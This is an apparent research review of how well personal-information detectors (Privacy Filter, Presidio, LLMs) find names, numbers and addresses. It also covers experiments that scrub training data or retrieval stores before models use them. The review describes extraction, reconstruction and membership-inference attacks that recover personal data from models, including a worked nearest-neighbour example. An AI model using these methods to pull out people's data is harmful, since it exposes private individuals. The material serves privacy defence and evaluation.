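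Sadani and Kumar measured an F1 of 0.587 on synthetic tax forms, payslips and bank statements, a test that OpenAI supplies with the filter. Dates accounted for 44.5% of the false alarms, and non-English addresses were the largest source of misses. In the same experiments, they found that a quarter of the real values survived.

The filter also depends heavily on clues in the text. De Bourcy and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 examples with a clue before the sensitive item ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), a similar number with the clue after it, and 1,200 with the item alone. The table shows the share of each set that the filter found.

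| Recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Passwords and other secrets | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All categories | 86% | 71% | 58% |

An email address is recognisable without context, but a phone number alone could be mistaken for many other kinds of number. In spreadsheets, forms and chat messages, the context may be in a column heading or an earlier message. The model card includes a test of this problem, in which a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. The filter found the number less often when the two statements were further apart.

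Unusual formats also cause errors. Recall was 67% when the digits of a number were written as words and 63% when extra spaces broke up the item. For addresses written with "[dot]" instead of a full stop, recall was 98% but precision was only 56%.

### Comparing the designs

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 benchmarks without further training and compared it with other detectors on some of them. The filter beat Presidio on every English benchmark of personal information. GPT-4o, an older general language model from OpenAI, did better than the filter on medical, legal and financial text, and worse on text with more regular formats.

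The filter's performance varied widely by type of item. On English customer-support messages, its F1 was 0.975 for email addresses, 0.394 for names and 0.304 for street addresses. A single score for all categories can therefore be fairly high mainly because the text contains many email addresses.

Uppala also trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, on examples from a few of the benchmarks. It outperformed Privacy Filter with 500 labelled examples on one synthetic English collection, and with 100 on customer-support messages in French, German and Spanish. Uppala counted overlapping spans as correct for XLM-RoBERTa but required exact matches from Privacy Filter, which may explain some of the difference. Still, this result and the SPY result suggest that a few hundred labelled examples of an organisation's own text can help more than a better general detector.

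REDACT covers a much wider range of information. It contains 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of item. The highly sensitive ones include health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth. Its builders made sure that nearly every pair of conditions, such as a language and a document format, occurs together in at least one record. Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records.

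| Detector | F1, overlapping spans | F1, exact spans | Recall, highly sensitive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

Presidio found 7% of the highly sensitive items, while the two general language models found about three quarters. Newer models have since overtaken those two models and would probably do better. Presidio mainly targets names, places and formatted identifiers, so it was unlikely to find a sentence about someone's illness. Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose. When a hospital prepares notes for research that needs the diagnoses, a detector that flags every one would be a nuisance.

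Presidio found 23% of the items that appeared in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

Vats and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the sensitive items. Synthetic text often mentions religion and illness in conspicuous words, which may make them easier to find than in real messages. People also found it hard to agree on how sensitive an item is. Two annotators agreed on 90.5% of items, but given how common each rating was, this was only slightly better than chance (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

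Language models do not outperform other detectors on every type of item, though. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, September 2026) compared spaCy, Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list personal details. It used 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones, with missing punctuation, typing errors, abbreviations or a mixture of languages. One messy example is "nm: John addr: 123 Main NY ph: 212-555-0123".

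| Recall, tidy text → messy text | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 97% → 95% | 73% → 78% |
| Places | 73% → 46% | 94% → 47% |
| Phone numbers | 80% → 76% | 100% → 100% |
| Social security numbers | 100% → 100% | 100% → 92% |
| IP addresses | 100% → 100% | 100% → 86% |
| Card numbers | 90% → 70% | 100% → 54% |

The language model missed 22.3% of the names in the messy text, while Presidio found every social security number. Messiness does not explain the missed names, since the model missed more of them (26.7%) in the tidy text. The model has only 3 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what a large model would miss. Unfamiliar text more clearly made places harder to detect, because both systems missed more than half of them once the text became messy. Invented town names, such as "Kellieborough", probably contributed.

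The drop for card numbers matters less for scrubbing because the language model usually found the number but labeled it a social security number. A program that masks everything the model lists would still remove it. The model's unreadable answers for 14 of the 560 messy examples are a more serious problem. Unless the program detects the failure and tries again, any personal information in those messages stays in the text.

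Zafar and Nowaczyk made all their messy examples by filling in each of 56 templates ten times, so they have far fewer independent tests than examples. Their results still support a detector that combines patterns for numbers in standard formats with a model for names and places.

### Ken Lay's name in the Enron emails

In *Contrastive Privacy*, Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) report one of the few recent tests on real messages. They used four detectors, at their most inclusive standard settings, to scrub 1,841 Enron emails that mention Ken Lay, the company's former chairman. Then they counted the emails that still contained his full name.

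| Detector | Emails still containing "Ken Lay" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | 225 | 12.22% |
| Presidio | 17 | 0.92% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 9 | 0.49% |
| Google Cloud DLP | 0 | 0% |

Lay was a public figure, and OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to leave public information in place. Some of the 225 may therefore result from that training rather than from error, so they are not a fair estimate of how often the filter misses an ordinary employee's name. But if the filter applied this policy consistently, it would presumably have left Lay's name in nearly all the emails, and it removed the name from about 88% of them. A company therefore cannot rely on the filter to keep or to remove public figures' names. The inconsistency also harms privacy, because one surviving mention can reveal who the masked person is in related emails.

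The count covers only the exact string "Ken Lay", so it would not include a surviving "Kenneth" or "Lay" alone, and it ignores context. To look for subtler leaks, Bissias and colleagues measured whether a scrubbed email was closer in meaning to the original version of another email about Lay than to that other email's scrubbed version. Google's tool had removed the name everywhere, but this test found an email from which many readers could still identify Lay. It accused the recipient of selling "$101 million worth of Enron stock" while urging employees to buy it.

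### Why the scores disagree

Privacy Filter's results show how much depends on the test. All of these are for the released version, without further training.

| Benchmark | Tester | What counts as correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | de Bourcy and colleagues | each token | 0.960 |
| PII-Masking-300k | de Bourcy and colleagues | exact span | 0.926 |
| PII-Masking-300k, 2,000 examples | Uppala | exact span | 0.855 |
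| SPY | de Bourcy and colleagues | each token | 0.545 |
| SPY, medical questions | Uppala | exact span | 0.464 |
| REDACT | Vats and colleagues | overlapping span | 0.512 |
| REDACT | Vats and colleagues | exact span | 0.171 |

On REDACT, changing only the matching method can change the score by a factor of three. Exact matching lowers scores for differences that do not affect privacy. For instance, Sadani and Kumar found that the filter sometimes includes the space before a name in its span, which would fail an exact match. Minko and colleagues found that exact scores for addresses were close to zero for every model they tested, because the models marked the street, city and flat number separately while the benchmark labeled the whole address as one span. Once their program merged the pieces, the best score rose to 0.687.

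Overlap matching has the opposite fault, because it gives a detector full credit for masking only "Maria" in "Maria Keller", although the surname is still readable. Zafar and Nowaczyk used this method and acknowledge that it makes redaction look better than it is. For scrubbing, the more useful measure is how much of each sensitive item is still readable, but few of these benchmarks report it.

Scores also depend on which labels testers include. De Bourcy and colleagues left out the PII-Masking-300k categories that the filter does not cover, and corrected some labels by rule even for the scores they call uncorrected. That may be why Uppala, using exact spans from the same collection, got 0.855 instead of 0.926.

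In *PIIBench*, Jha (2026) merged ten public datasets, converted more than 80 kinds of label to 48, and tested eight systems on 3,383 labelled items. Presidio had the highest F1, at only 0.1385.

PIIBench is better evidence that the datasets are incompatible than that all eight detectors are bad. About a quarter of the labelled items are accounting terms from company filings, such as revenue and assets, which are not personal information. The label for a person covers gender, age, height and eye colour as well as names, so a detector that finds every name still misses many "persons". Presidio's F1 for email addresses was only 0.13, although they have a regular format and other testers find them easy to detect. This suggests that much of the lost score came from converting and matching the labels.

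### Cisco's relabelling

In October 2026, Hsu and Berlin directly measured the effect of conflicting labels. They wrote detailed definitions of 12 types of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini use them to relabel two synthetic benchmarks, AI4Privacy (a newer collection from the makers of PII-Masking-300k) and Nvidia's Nemotron-PII. They then scored the same detector predictions against both the old and new labels.

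On AI4Privacy, the new definitions removed the label from 59 to 86% of the examples originally labelled as containing a card, driving licence, passport, social security or tax number, depending on the category. In a typical case, the benchmark labels "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Words that name the category, such as "passport" or "SSN", appeared in 54.2% of the examples that kept their label but in only 0.24% of those that lost it.

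On Nemotron, the new labels mostly added items, nearly all of them IP addresses inside web addresses. The original benchmark had labelled these only as web addresses.

Changing the labels changed the results drastically:

| Recall | Detector | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers, AI4Privacy | Cisco's detector | 24% | 92% |
| Social security numbers, AI4Privacy | Nvidia's GLiNER | 13% | 49% |
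| Passport numbers, AI4Privacy | Fastino's GLiNER2 | 20% | 83% |
| IP addresses, Nemotron | Cisco's detector | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| IP addresses, Nemotron | Nvidia's GLiNER | 99.5% | 72.1% |

The recall of Cisco's detector for social security numbers rose by 69 percentage points without any change to the detector. Two detectors that had seemed equally good at finding IP addresses turned out to be 27 points apart. Nvidia had trained its version of GLiNER on Nemotron's training examples, so the detector had probably learned to ignore the addresses that the benchmark did not count.

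Some of the new labels are also wrong, however. Hsu and Berlin used two other language models to judge a sample of the disagreements. The models chose the new labels for nearly all the IP addresses, but for only 68% and 72% of the items removed from AI4Privacy. Some of the other removed items were genuine identifiers in less familiar formats, such as a Swiss social security number. Cisco also trained its detector on labels made with the same definitions, which gives it an advantage under the new scoring. The detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons using the new labels and 9 of 14 using the old ones.

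The best definition also depends on what the detector is for. Cisco's definition suits a system that raises an alarm when a user sends out a passport number, because that system must identify the kind of number it has found. A scrubber doesn't need to do this. If YV9022888 really is someone's passport number, storing it is just as dangerous without the word "passport" beside it. There is therefore a case for using the old labels to test scrubbers, and the detectors' low scores against them may reflect a real risk.

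### Languages and scripts

Detectors also score lower on unfamiliar languages, though it is hard to say how much lower. De Bourcy and colleagues report F1 scores for Privacy Filter of 0.895 on synthetic Russian text, 0.878 on Arabic and 0.758 on Hausa. Uppala tested Privacy Filter on people's names in encyclopaedic and news text, and found an F1 of 0.027 for Ukrainian and 0.038 for Farsi, which use the same scripts as Russian and Arabic respectively.

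The script is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Italian uses the Latin alphabet, yet the filter's F1 for Italian was 0.921 on PII-Masking-300k and about 0.05 in Uppala's test. Uppala's test covers only names, whereas OpenAI's tests also include email addresses and numbers, which look similar in every language. Many people named in encyclopaedic text are presumably public figures, whom the filter may be designed to ignore. But neither point explains why the filter scored 0.397 on English names in the same test and almost zero on Ukrainian ones.

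Uppala checked whether the filter does badly when it has to break words into many tokens, but the data did not fit that explanation. Bengali words break into the most tokens, 2.42 on average, yet the F1 for Bengali was 0.198. Farsi words break into only 1.65 tokens. Uppala suspects that the filter's training data included too little text in some languages, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

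Other detectors have similar gaps. Cisco's detector found about 97% or more of card, social security and tax numbers in six European languages but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu, counting only the numbers that both the old and new labels include. A company that scrubs multilingual text with one detector will therefore protect some customers much less than others.

### False alarms in millions of conversations

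Unlike real traffic, most benchmarks consist largely of text that contains personal information. A detector can therefore have good precision on a benchmark and still flag a lot of harmless text in use. Hsu and Berlin cite a September 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who developed the detector PII-Tracer, as evidence that this happens.

Hsu and Berlin compared detectors under more realistic conditions, using 100,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. For each detector and each type of identifier, they set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged at most 100 conversations (0.1%).

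At the same rate, a chat service that stores ten million conversations a day would have up to 10,000 false alarms a day for passport numbers alone. If the detector covers 12 types of personal information and the false alarms do not overlap, the daily total could reach 120,000. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 2,000 hours.

The share of a detector's alarms that are false depends on how often the text contains the information it looks for. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the conversations that contain a passport number.

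| Conversations containing a passport number | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |

So the same detector's flags can be correct 90% of the time or less than 10% of the time. Precision measured on a benchmark full of passport numbers is a poor guide to either case.

False alarms do less harm in a scrubber than in a system that blocks messages or calls in a reviewer. If a scrubber deletes a harmless number from one conversation in a thousand, the model trained on the result will hardly differ. But keeping false alarms that rare lowers recall. At the 0.1% limit and with Cisco's labels, Nvidia's GLiNER found 69% of the card numbers in AI4Privacy and Fastino's GLiNER2 found 57%. A developer scrubbing text before storage can usually set a lower threshold, which finds more of the real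 numbers and deletes more harmless ones. Even at their most inclusive settings, three of the four detectors in the Enron test left Lay's name in some of the emails.

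## Experiments that train models on scrubbed text

Tests of detectors measure how many identifiers scrubbing leaves in a text, but not how many of those a model will repeat after training on it. To find out, researchers have to train models on scrubbed and unscrubbed copies of the same text and attack both models, which few have done. In their experiments, scrubbing reduces leakage a great deal, although the best-known result makes the reduction look more complete than it was. The loss of usefulness was almost zero in the best case, while in the worst a chatbot put placeholders in a third of the replies that called for personal details.

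### Four versions of GPT-2

Lukas and colleagues ran the experiment that later work builds on. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on three collections of real text. One held 118,161 short passages, each stating a single fact, from European Court of Human Rights cases. The others were Enron emails and Yelp reviews of health services such as dentists and psychologists.

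Their scrubber combined Presidio with a detection model from Flair, another language-processing library, and replaced the spans it found with [MASK]. It looked for 21 types of item. Besides names, places and phone numbers, these included sums of money, percentages, the names of laws and plain numbers such as "12", so the scrubber removed a lot of text that identifies nobody.

The researchers trained models on the original text, on the original text with differential privacy (ε = 8), on scrubbed text, and on scrubbed text with differential privacy. They then tested the models with extraction, reconstruction and inference attacks. For extraction, they generated about four million tokens from a model and ignored any personal information that the public GPT-2 also produced, since it could have come from pretraining rather than the private text. The table gives their results for a GPT-2 with 774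 million parameters trained on the court cases.

| | No protection | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on unseen text | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Extraction: share of personal information recovered | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction: correct guesses | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference: correct choices from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference score | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

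An attacker who picks at random from 100 candidates is right 1% of the time, so by these measures scrubbing stopped all three attacks. Models trained with differential privacy still leaked a little, but they never produced an item that occurred only once in the training text, whereas the unprotected models sometimes did. The remaining 3% therefore consists of repeated details, which differential privacy protects less well.

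Lukas and colleagues report leakage from scrubbed models only for the court cases. The Enron emails would probably have been a harder test because they contain more typing errors and informal language.

### Recognising a training sentence

The last row of the table gives results for a fourth attack, membership inference. The attacker already has a sentence and wants to know whether it was in the training data. This can matter even if the attacker learns no new words. If a cancer clinic trained the model on its notes, a "yes" reveals that the person in the sentence was a patient there.

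Lukas and colleagues tested whether an attack could tell if a sentence was in a model's training data. They trained extra models on similar text and checked whether the target model predicted the sentence unusually well compared with those models. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random training sentence above a random sentence from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

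Scrubbing lowered the attack's score only from 0.96 to 0.82. When a name is masked, the model can still memorise the rest of the sentence. The harm is usually smaller than in the other attacks, because the attacker must already have the sentence. But a hospital that wants to hide whose notes it used cannot rely on scrubbing alone.

Adding differential privacy to scrubbing lowered the score to 0.5 and left perplexity at 16. In this experiment, at least, a developer who already scrubbed heavily would have lost almost no model performance by adding differential privacy.

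### Why the zeros are too good

Lukas and colleagues used the same detectors to scrub the text and to determine what counted as personal information when they measured leaks, which is a serious weakness in their findings of zero leakage. If the detectors missed a name, it stayed in the training text, but extracting it would not have counted as a leak.

Suppose the court cases contain 1,000 names and the detectors find 900. Scrubbing removes those 900, so the model trains on text that still contains the other 100. If it leaks names at the same rate as the unprotected model, it will repeat 23 of them. None of the 23 is on the list, so the experiment records 0% leakage, although 2.3% of all the names have leaked.

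Lukas and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe their measurements as a lower bound. They used the same detectors for both jobs because few large datasets are labeled by hand. The Text Anonymization Benchmark is hand-labeled, but it was too small to train a useful model with differential privacy. They cite recall of 84 to 93% for a detector trained on that benchmark's labels, and conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage.

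A detector can catch a name in one sentence and miss it in the next, and the model could then learn the name from the mention that survived. The experiment could have detected this kind of leak, because a name caught even once would be on the list, but it found practically none. The result therefore supports scrubbing for names that the detectors recognise at least some of the time, but provides no evidence about names that they never recognise.

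Li and colleagues later got a weaker result on the same court cases. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a Meta model with about nine times as many parameters as the earlier model, on text they had scrubbed with Flair. Then they gave the model the beginnings of training passages and checked whether it filled in the personal information that followed.

| | No protection | Scrubbing | Differential privacy (ε = 8) |
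|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on unseen text | 7.53 | 14.01 | 8.02 |
| Personal information extracted | 24.2% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Membership inference score, four methods | 0.95–0.98 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.49–0.51 |

They do not explain where the 4% comes from. Some of it may be details that Flair missed in the training text. Some is probably guesswork, because a passage about a country's courts can reveal the city. In a related test, Llama-2 correctly completed 2.6% of the places, but less than 1% of the names and dates, before it had trained on any of the cases. The share that the scrubbed model had memorised is therefore probably below 4%.

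Differential privacy looks better here than in the GPT-2 experiment. It leaked slightly less than scrubbing and barely raised perplexity, while scrubbing nearly doubled perplexity. But perplexity is a somewhat unfair measure of scrubbing, because scrubbing is meant to keep the model from seeing the names in a collection, and a model that has never seen them will predict them badly.

### A chatbot trained on scrubbed conversations

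GPT-2 only continues a text, whereas a company today is more likely to fine-tune a chat model on its users' conversations. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested that case in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They started from real medical and legal questions on Reddit and had a language model add follow-up requests that need personal details, such as requests to find a nearby clinic, edit an email to a doctor or draft a court filing. They gave each user an invented name, address, email address and date of birth. Inventing these details avoids a problem with the Enron emails and court cases, which a model may have seen before fine-tuning because they are public.

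Their attack starts with a person's name, sometimes with other facts about the person, and searches for the city, email address or date of birth that the model considers most likely. Against Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, an attacker with a redacted copy of the conversation and 50 guesses did much better after fine-tuning:

| Correct within 50 guesses, medical data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on unscrubbed text |
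|---|---|---|
| City | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Email address | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 2.6% |

Each person appeared in fewer than three conversations on average, so a model can leak a detail that doesn't appear many times in its training data. Larger models leaked more. With five guesses, fine-tuning didn't raise the success rate for email addresses in a 3-billion-parameter model, but it raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 13.8 points in a 14-billion-parameter model.

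Furukawa and Oprea then scrubbed the conversations with Presidio, using typed placeholders, and fine-tuned the model again. The model's performance dropped very little by the usual measures.

| | Medical, original | Medical, scrubbed | Legal, original | Legal, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.25 | 2.37 |
| Overlap in wording with the reference reply (BLEU) | 25.3 | 24.9 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
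| Similarity in meaning to the reference reply | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.735 |
| Replies without stray placeholders | 100% | 64.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

The last row covers only replies that call for personal details, where the damage is clear. When a user supplied a list of clinics and asked which were nearby, the scrubbed model might write PERSON instead of a clinic's name. It had learned this from its training data, in which the model replies had placeholders in the same positions. More than a third of the medical replies contained at least one placeholder.

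A program could try to replace the placeholders with the right details before the user sees them. But Presidio had often labelled clinics, law firms and addresses as people or dates, and the model learned those mistakes. A program that relied on the labels would put the user's name where the clinic's name should be.

The measure is crude because it counts any reply without a placeholder as usable, even one that names the wrong clinic. The unscrubbed model's 100% is also less impressive than it looks, since its training conversations contained no placeholders. The figures measure only how often scrubbing led to a placeholder in a reply, and the scrubbed model may also have made errors that they don't capture.

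### What Presidio left in the conversations

Because Furukawa and Oprea had invented the personal details, they knew where these were and did not need a detector to find them. This lets them check the scrubber independently, which Lukas and colleagues could not do. These are their results for the medical conversations:

| | Share masked | Share masked with the right label | Share of masks that covered personal information |
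|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 100% | 99% | 69% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 99% | 78% | 99% |
| Places | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| Dates | 100% | 100% | 13% |

In Furukawa and Oprea's detailed results, Presidio left 38% of the mentions of places unmasked, a large share that included street addresses and postcodes. In their discussion, they write that nearly half remained unmasked, but that figure also counts places that Presidio masked under the wrong label. Wrong labels harm the replies but not the users' privacy.

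Presidio found every date of birth, but for each one it also masked almost seven other items, including medication quantities. In a medical chatbot, this extra masking removes useful information without protecting anyone's privacy.

The figures deserve some caution because the results for the legal conversations are the same to two decimal places in all but one case, which is surprising for such different text.

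Furukawa and Oprea do not report running their attack on the scrubbed models, so their experiment measures how scrubbing affects model performance but not how much it reduces leakage. The detection results show that Presidio removed every email address, so an attacker should do no better on those than with the model before fine-tuning. Cities could still leak, because many stayed in the training text.

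### Do models trained on patient records leak?

Researchers working with clinical text have mostly studied BERT, an older design that learns by filling in hidden words. Developers use it to classify or label text, not to write it. Whether such a model needs scrubbed training data depends partly on how much it would leak otherwise.

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on notes from MIMIC-III, a widely used research collection of intensive-care records. The collection's creators had already removed the patients' names, so the researchers filled the gaps with invented ones to imitate unscrubbed notes. They then tried to use the trained model to find out which illnesses each of 27,906 named patients had.

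The simplest attack used a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with" followed by a gap, and compared how well the model thought different illnesses fitted. It ranked an illness the patient had above one the patient did not have 61% of the time. Ignoring the name and ranking illnesses by how common they are was right 93% of the time, so an attacker would have learned more from general hospital statistics than from the model.

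One reason may be that the notes rarely mention names, as only 0.3% of sentences contain a surname. Lehman and colleagues therefore trained another model on notes with the patient's name at the start of every sentence, but it did no better in this attack.

Having the models write text gave mixed results. When the model trained on ordinary notes wrote a sentence with both a patient's name and an illness, the patient had that illness 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for a BERT that had never seen the notes. This suggests some memorisation. But the figure was 4.2% for the model trained on notes with a name in every sentence, which should have leaked most. That model did reveal patients' names, even though it rarely matched them to the right illnesses. Of the 100 names that the attack ranked as most likely to be memorised, 84 belonged to patients, compared with 34 for the BERT that had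 never seen the notes.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that recovering patients' details from BERT is not trivial, but still advise hospitals to release only models trained on de-identified text. They also warn that models designed to write text may memorise more. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) supports that warning with private German patient records from an orthopaedics department in Munich. Fine-tuning on real records sometimes made dates and postcodes harder to extract than from the original model, but names remained at risk, so they are the main concern for a hospital that fine-tunes a model to write text.

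### Two million Swedish records

Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of how scrubbing affects a clinical model's usefulness, reported in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*. They used 17.9 gigabytes of text from more than two million Swedish patient records, in which a detector flagged 84 million sensitive items. They made one scrubbed version by replacing each item with a surrogate, and another by deleting every sentence that contained an item, which reduced the text by about 19%.

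They continued training a general Swedish BERT on each version and compared the results with a model trained on the original records. The six test tasks included assigning diagnosis codes, finding mentions of drugs and symptoms, judging how certain a diagnosis was, and recognising harmful side effects. All three models did better than the general Swedish BERT, and neither form of scrubbing caused a discernible drop overall. The model trained on surrogates beat the one trained on real records in some tasks.

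This is strong evidence that scrubbing doesn't have to harm a model of this kind, because the detector also made many mistakes. About 15% of what it flagged as places were something else, so replacing those words with surrogates put false place names into harmless sentences.

The one exception was that the model trained without the deleted sentences was noticeably worse at finding identifiers in clinical text, presumably because it had seen so few of them. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) had reported a similar result for a BERT trained on MIMIC notes with placeholders. That model outperformed general models on other clinical tasks but not at finding identifiers, and its developers suspected that the placeholders were the reason. A hospital that hopes to use its own scrubbed notes to build its next scrubber would therefore do better to use surrogates.

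Vakili and colleagues scrubbed only the general training text. The smaller labelled datasets used to train the models for each task still contained real details, which the finished models might memorise. In *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) replaced real details with surrogates in both kinds of text and again found no deterioration across five tasks.

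The Swedish experiments provide less evidence about privacy. In the 2022 study, the detector found 97% of names, 55% of full dates and 40% of phone numbers. Given how many items it flagged, those rates imply that roughly 800,000 mentions of names and more than a million phone numbers remained in the version with surrogates. These estimates are crude because they rely on a labelled collection of only 4,480 items.

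Vakili and colleagues argue that their models should nevertheless be safe to share with other researchers, because BERT rarely leaks training data, an attacker who extracted a name could not easily tell whether it was real, and nobody could know in advance whose names the detector had missed. The last reason is weaker than it seems, because someone with an unusual surname has reason to expect that the detector missed theirs. The team did not test their argument by attacking the models.

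### When scrubbing costs little

Scrubbing barely lowers a model's performance when the removed details are a small part of the text and the task does not depend on them, as with the diagnosis codes, but it lowers performance a lot when the model has to predict or use those details.

Part of the variation in perplexity comes from the share of tokens that are names, dates and numbers, because perplexity averages over all tokens. If scrubbing makes a model give each of these tokens a hundredth of its former probability and changes nothing else, perplexity is multiplied by 100 to the power of their share of the text. It rises by 58% if they are one token in ten, and by less than 5% if they are one in a hundred.

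Court judgments are full of names and dates, and Lukas and colleagues' scrubber also removed numbers and the names of laws. The unprotected GPT-2 had a perplexity of 9, which rose to 14 when the researchers masked the personal information in its output. The scrubbed model's perplexity was 16, so most of the increase seems to come from no longer predicting such details, and only a little from worse language in general.

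The same arithmetic explains why Furukawa and Oprea's chatbot had almost normal perplexity but many spoiled replies. One placeholder among 200 words hardly changes the average, but it can make an email to a doctor unusable. Developers who check only perplexity after scrubbing would miss this, so they also need to test the model on requests that involve names, places and dates.

Results for tasks that don't depend on identity are mostly reassuring outside the Swedish studies too. *Evaluating the Impact of Text De-Identification on Downstream NLP Tasks* compared six ways of removing personal names, using two models and nine tasks, and found a relatively small drop in performance. The clinical results are not all consistent, though. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, cite a study by Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues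 of five clinical tasks, in which the losses varied.

Deußer and colleagues' own experiment shows how much the task matters. They scrubbed the prompts given to five already trained models, not the training text, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about training. They replaced names and places with consistent pseudonyms, and a program restored the originals in the answers before scoring.

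The models typically lost less than five percentage points on tests of school science, common sense and following instructions, but between 22 and 47 points on a test that required them to find answers in supplied documents. Scores on a test of popular misconceptions stayed the same or rose, perhaps because the names had been prompting the models to repeat false associations.

Scrubbing lowered the scores of the strongest models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini, the most. Deußer and colleagues suggest that these models rely more on information about who or what a text describes. Weak models' scores also could not fall as far, since one of these models scored zero on two of the tests with or without scrubbing.

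In a further comparison on GPT-4o mini, consistent pseudonyms did significantly better than a single fixed mark, which makes it impossible to tell two people in the same document apart. Telling the model that the text was anonymised did not help.

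## Experiments that scrub the datastore a model retrieves from

Keeping private text in a datastore instead of the training data does not stop it from leaking. In the main experiment on such a store, scrubbing phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses stopped them from leaking and hardly affected the model's predictions. The experiment produced no good defence against attackers who want whole emails. Newer systems paste entire passages into the prompt, and the effect of scrubbing on their answers varies more. Replacing every detected name, age and drug roughly halved the answers' scores in one test, while masking ID numbers improved the answers in another.

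### How a nearest-neighbour model uses its store

A nearest-neighbour language model combines an ordinary model's prediction of the next token with a prediction looked up in stored text. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced the design in *Generalization through Memorization*. It works as follows:

1. An encoder, usually the language model itself, reads the stored text. For each token, it turns the words before that token into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar contexts. This vector is the key.
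2. The program saves each key together with the token that came next, which is the value.
3. When a user types a prompt, the encoder turns the prompt into a vector as well, called the query.
4. The program finds the k keys nearest to the query.
5. A softmax turns the distances into weights that add up to 1. A neighbour at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/t), where the temperature t controls how strongly the nearest ones dominate. Adding up the weights of all neighbours with the same value gives that token's probability, p_kNN.
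6. The program mixes this with the language model's own probability, p_LM, using the formula p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM. The number λ sets how much the store counts.

In this example, an attacker types "ring Keller's sister on" into a model whose store contains the invented medical note. The phone number counts as a single token, the program finds three neighbours, and the temperature is 1.

| Value stored with the neighbour | Distance | exp(−distance) | Weight |
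|---|---|---|---|
| 555-0143 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 |
| "Monday" | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| "arrival" | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

If λ is 0.3 and the language model alone gives the number a probability of 0.01, the mixture gives it 0.3 × 0.665 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.21. Once the hospital replaces the number in the store, its probability falls to 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. That is slightly below the model's own 0.01 because the store's share of the probability now goes entirely to other tokens.

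Scrubbing protects the number much less if it misses a copy. If the second neighbour also held the number and the scrubber removed only the first copy, the probability would be 0.3 × 0.245 + 0.007, or about 0.08, which is eight times the probability from the model alone.

Retrieval appeals to people with private collections of text because a model can use the text without further training. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of 3 billion tokens. It had a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion. The datastore helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. Scrubbing removes many of these details, so it might undo much of the benefit.

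### Phone numbers and addresses in the Enron emails

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, tested scrubbing the datastore, using the smallest GPT-2 and a store of Enron emails. They distinguished two risks: the leak of a specific piece of text that identifies someone, such as a phone number (targeted), and the leak of whole passages, any of which an attacker might want (untargeted).

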